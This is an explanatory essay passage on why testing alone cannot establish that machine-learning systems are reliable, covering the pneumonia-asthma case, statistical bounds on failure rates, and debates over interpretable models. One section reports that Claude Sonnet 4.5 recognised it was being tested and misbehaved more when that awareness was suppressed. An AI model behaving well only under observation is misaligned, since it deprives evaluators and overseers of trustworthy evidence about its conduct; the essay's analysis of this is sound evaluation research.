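Véliz and colleagues reply that reliability can lapse without anyone noticing. They imagine a network that diagnoses how severe a patient's cancer is and has learned to expect severe cancers in a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the network still expects severe cancers there. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and the patients recover, so each unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would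 reveal the problem.

They also worry that people trust automated advice too readily, and that a treatment recommendation can depend on an unstated judgement about how much pain is worth an extra month of life. A doctor who treats the output as one piece of evidence can partly correct for this. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds the case compelling against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

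The factory example depends on the test data differing from conditions in later use. Lipton argues more generally that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability would serve no purpose. People have reason to want more than accuracy when the score that training improves differs from what they care about.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

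The best-known case of such a difference comes from a project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one set of records their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

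The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, though it was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The records did show this, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care helped them so much that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A model that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

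Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed this. To take invented figures, suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the 20% figure. But a model that predicts 5% matches the hospitals' records, while one that predicts 20% appears to overestimate the risk fourfold, so the more dangerous model scores better on the test.

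The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant patients had also received extra care, the networks might have learned a similar pattern that put those patients at risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but an engineer could correct this by changing a single weight.

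London argues instead that the model predicted who dies under current care, which the data could support, and that the mistake was to use those predictions to answer another question. On this view, the remedy is to test the system on the decision it will inform. That is sound advice, and it applies to readable models too, since people can mistake a visible association for a cause. But someone found this problem by reading a rule, whereas a trial that used the model to send asthmatic patients home might have revealed it through their deaths.

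Reading the model worked because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a different readable model on one of the old sets of records, it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody in the original study had recognised these patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause.

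### How much testing is enough

Even a test that asks the right question can establish only so much. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large enough to make that chance less than 5%, a clean record counts strongly against it. The borderline case is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, so pn is about 3 and p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

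Testing is useful for modest requirements. If a system handles 3,000 cases without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that a system meets the limit Levy and Perl cite for flight control, one failure in a billion hours, would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. Simulation is faster, but even if all 1.5 million simulated encounters for ACAS Xu had passed without a failure, they could have ruled out only failure rates above one in 500,000 encounters.

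One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the network, they have a different network, and they have to start counting trials again unless they can show that the repair had no side effects.

Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by combining components. If two components each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Showing that one component fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft could fly in about four months. But two networks that both learned to steer by the grass beside a road would both go wrong at a bridge with no grass, so their failures would not be independent. Establishing independence requires knowing something about what causes the failures.

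Levy and Perl's statistical tools do not avoid the problem. Their method for a whole category of inputs, gRoMA, draws inputs at random, estimates how often small changes to each would cause an error, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on how far this average may be from the true value. Keeping that error below a margin m with 95% confidence requires about 1.5/m² inputs, which is 15,000 for a margin of 0.01 and 1.5 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion. The tools also treat failures as random accidents, so they do not cover deliberate attacks.

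### When tests do not resemble use

These calculations are valid only if the trials resemble the system's later use. Levy and Perl accept that statistical estimates depend on how testers choose their samples. Pomerleau's network could have driven along grassy roadsides for a million miles without anyone learning what it would do at a bridge. Those miles would not have been independent trials either, because one stretch of grass is much like the next.

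Unlike drugs, language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes testing them harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in Anthropic's standard tests. When researchers suppressed its internal signal for being tested, its rate of misbehaviour in those tests rose from 0% to about 8%.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its n tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) tests are informative, so the limit on its failure rate is 3/(n(1 − r)) instead of 3/n. If the model passes 10,000 tests but recognises 99% of them, the limit is 3%, not 0.03%. If it recognises every test, passing them all gives no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

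Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but the model's answers alone may not reveal how many it recognised as tests, because it can recognise one without saying so. The researchers at Anthropic learned more because they could find part of the relevant activity inside the model. Their 8% shows that the 0% could not be accepted without further checks, but it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because suppressing a signal may disturb other behaviour too. The ACAS Xu networks are much less exposed to this problem because they receive only five numbers, which give them little to distinguish a simulated encounter from a real one.

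### People are hard to read too

An examiner passes a new driver after watching them drive for less than an hour, without requiring billions of failure-free hours or examining how the driver's brain works. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people who reject opaque algorithms are applying a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too.

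A lender may form an opinion of an applicant within seconds, based on clothes and grooming, then justify it with respectable financial reasons. People are often wrong about their own motives, and neuroscientists cannot trace a judge's sentence through the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues object in particular to a British House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that systems with a substantial effect on someone's life must be able to give a full and satisfactory explanation of their decisions. The committee was willing to delay the use of neural networks until they could provide such explanations.

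Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but for algorithms they prefer the kind of explanation that people give each other to an account of internal workings. Saying that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her behaviour better than a list of the states of her neurons would. The first explanation appeals to beliefs and desires, an approach that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance.

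Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the control software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation is correct but doesn't help prevent another crash. To do that, engineers had to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people choose how an algorithm works and can change it, so they bear more responsibility for its decisions than for those of another person.

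The crash is good evidence that engineers need to know about a system's design, but the software involved was conventional. Günther and Kasirzadeh expect algorithms to be easier to explain at this level than brains because their architecture is easier to specify. But people already know a neural network's architecture, and Pomerleau could not have learned about the grass from it.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that algorithms may be as transparent as people but still thinks they should meet a higher standard. Human thinking is opaque in much the same way from one person to the next, and its faults are familiar. AI systems vary widely and change quickly, so their hidden processes may produce faults that nobody has seen before. Hill's examples range from new and better-hidden forms of racial discrimination to fears that an AI could destroy humanity, though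 the argument does not depend on the more extreme ones.

This explains why a short driving test can be enough. The examiner samples a few skills and relies on long experience of people for the rest. From that experience, the examiner can assume that a driver who stops for pedestrians in the morning will still see them when the bus shelter has a new poster. Nobody has such experience with a new network. Even the 50 copies of ResNet-50, all trained by the same procedure, differed markedly on pixelated photographs.

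So the double-standard charge holds against anyone who demands explanations from machines simply because they are machines, but not against someone who demands more evidence about a less familiar kind of system. On Hill's reasoning, we should demand less extra evidence if networks turn out to be stable, similar to each other and safe. Lipton suggests checking whether a model goes wrong on the same cases as people. If it does, little is lost by handing over control, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, keeping a person in charge may always be worthwhile.

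### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when stakes are high, people should use a model they can read instead of trusting an opaque one or trying to explain it. An explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and people don't know which cases those are.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular data, whose inputs already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program with more than 130 inputs, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Having fewer inputs also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130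 entries contain at least one mistake.

A computer found this model's three rules by searching through data, so nobody intended each rule individually. P1 is therefore roughly as true of this model as of a neural network, but anyone can still read the model.

Equal accuracy on one task might only mean that the task is hard and the extra inputs contain little useful information. Caruana and colleagues provide broader evidence. Their readable model gives each input its own graph, which shows how much each value adds to the risk, and includes some graphs for pairs of inputs. The total determines the prediction, so a doctor who distrusts the asthma graph can redraw it. They compared this model with logistic regression and with two methods that combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The figures are AUCs:

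| Model | Readable | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Graphs for inputs and pairs | yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | no | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, so they performed about as well as the graphs. The second task is a weaker example of a readable model, because it has almost 4,000 inputs and the model has more than 4,000 graphs. Caruana and colleagues say that usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient, so a doctor can study a single prediction but not the whole model.

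Rudin adds that interpreting a model can help people improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these helped much more.

This evidence does not apply to pictures or text, because their raw inputs mean little individually. A three-rule model of bail decisions can use a defendant's age, but a three-rule model of photographs would have to use the brightness of particular points, and moving the camera slightly would make the rules useless. The points must first be turned into things like wheels and faces, and only trained networks do this well. Words have meanings, but the meaning of a sentence depends on how they combine, and a table of word counts is the same for "the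 dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy. For example, a model might support its label with similar pictures from its training data. That would help a person spot some mistakes, but a network would normally still determine which pictures count as similar. For language, the nearest equivalent is OpenAI's sparse transformers, which are partly readable but need far more computation to train and run than ordinary models.

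*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out a rule Rudin favors, under which nobody could use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. According to the paper, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make such decisions. The rule would probably do little harm in bail and loan decisions. For a pedestrian detector, it would be close to impossible to meet, because it is very hard to rule out models nobody has thought of. A more practical rule would require the developer to make a serious attempt at an interpretable model and publish how it compares with the black box.

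### What understanding is needed for

Whether people need to understand a system depends on what they want to do with it. Approving it for a stable setting requires the least understanding. If one failure in 1,000 cases is tolerable, the network is frozen, and the tests come from the same conditions as its use, a few thousand good tests may be enough. Collins's cruise-level adviser is close to this case, since its mistakes mostly waste fuel and an older algorithm can supply the right answers.

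Finding the cause of a failure requires more than a test score, which can show that a system failed in 3% of cases but not whether those failures have one cause or many. Engineers who understand a machine's components can adjust the one at fault. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reports Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora's view that when a task involves many decisions, as driving does, a network cannot efficiently learn which decision caused a failure.

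Understanding a system is also valuable when its setting is about to change, because test results from the old setting may no longer apply. Researchers at Virginia Tech built a network that answered questions about pictures by looking at one small patch at a time, almost as accurately as the best people. When they asked whether a room's window had drapes, it looked at the bottom of the picture instead of looking for the window, and stopped if it found a bed. This was apparently because windows with drapes in its training pictures tended to be in bedrooms. Its score did not reveal this shortcut, but anyone who knew about it could predict that the network would make mistakes in a furniture shop.

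Nautilus describes a similar case from 1996 involving a circuit instead of a neural network. Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had a computer design a circuit to tell two tones apart by trying thousands of arrangements of components. The final circuit worked almost perfectly, but it stopped working when components that weren't connected to the rest were removed. Thompson eventually discovered that they affected the others through faint electromagnetic interference, which engineers normally try to prevent. When he copied the layout to another batch of components, or even changed the temperature, the circuit failed completely. Testing could have revealed this weakness, but only if someone had thought to vary the components or the temperature. An engineer who knew about the interference would have tried those first.
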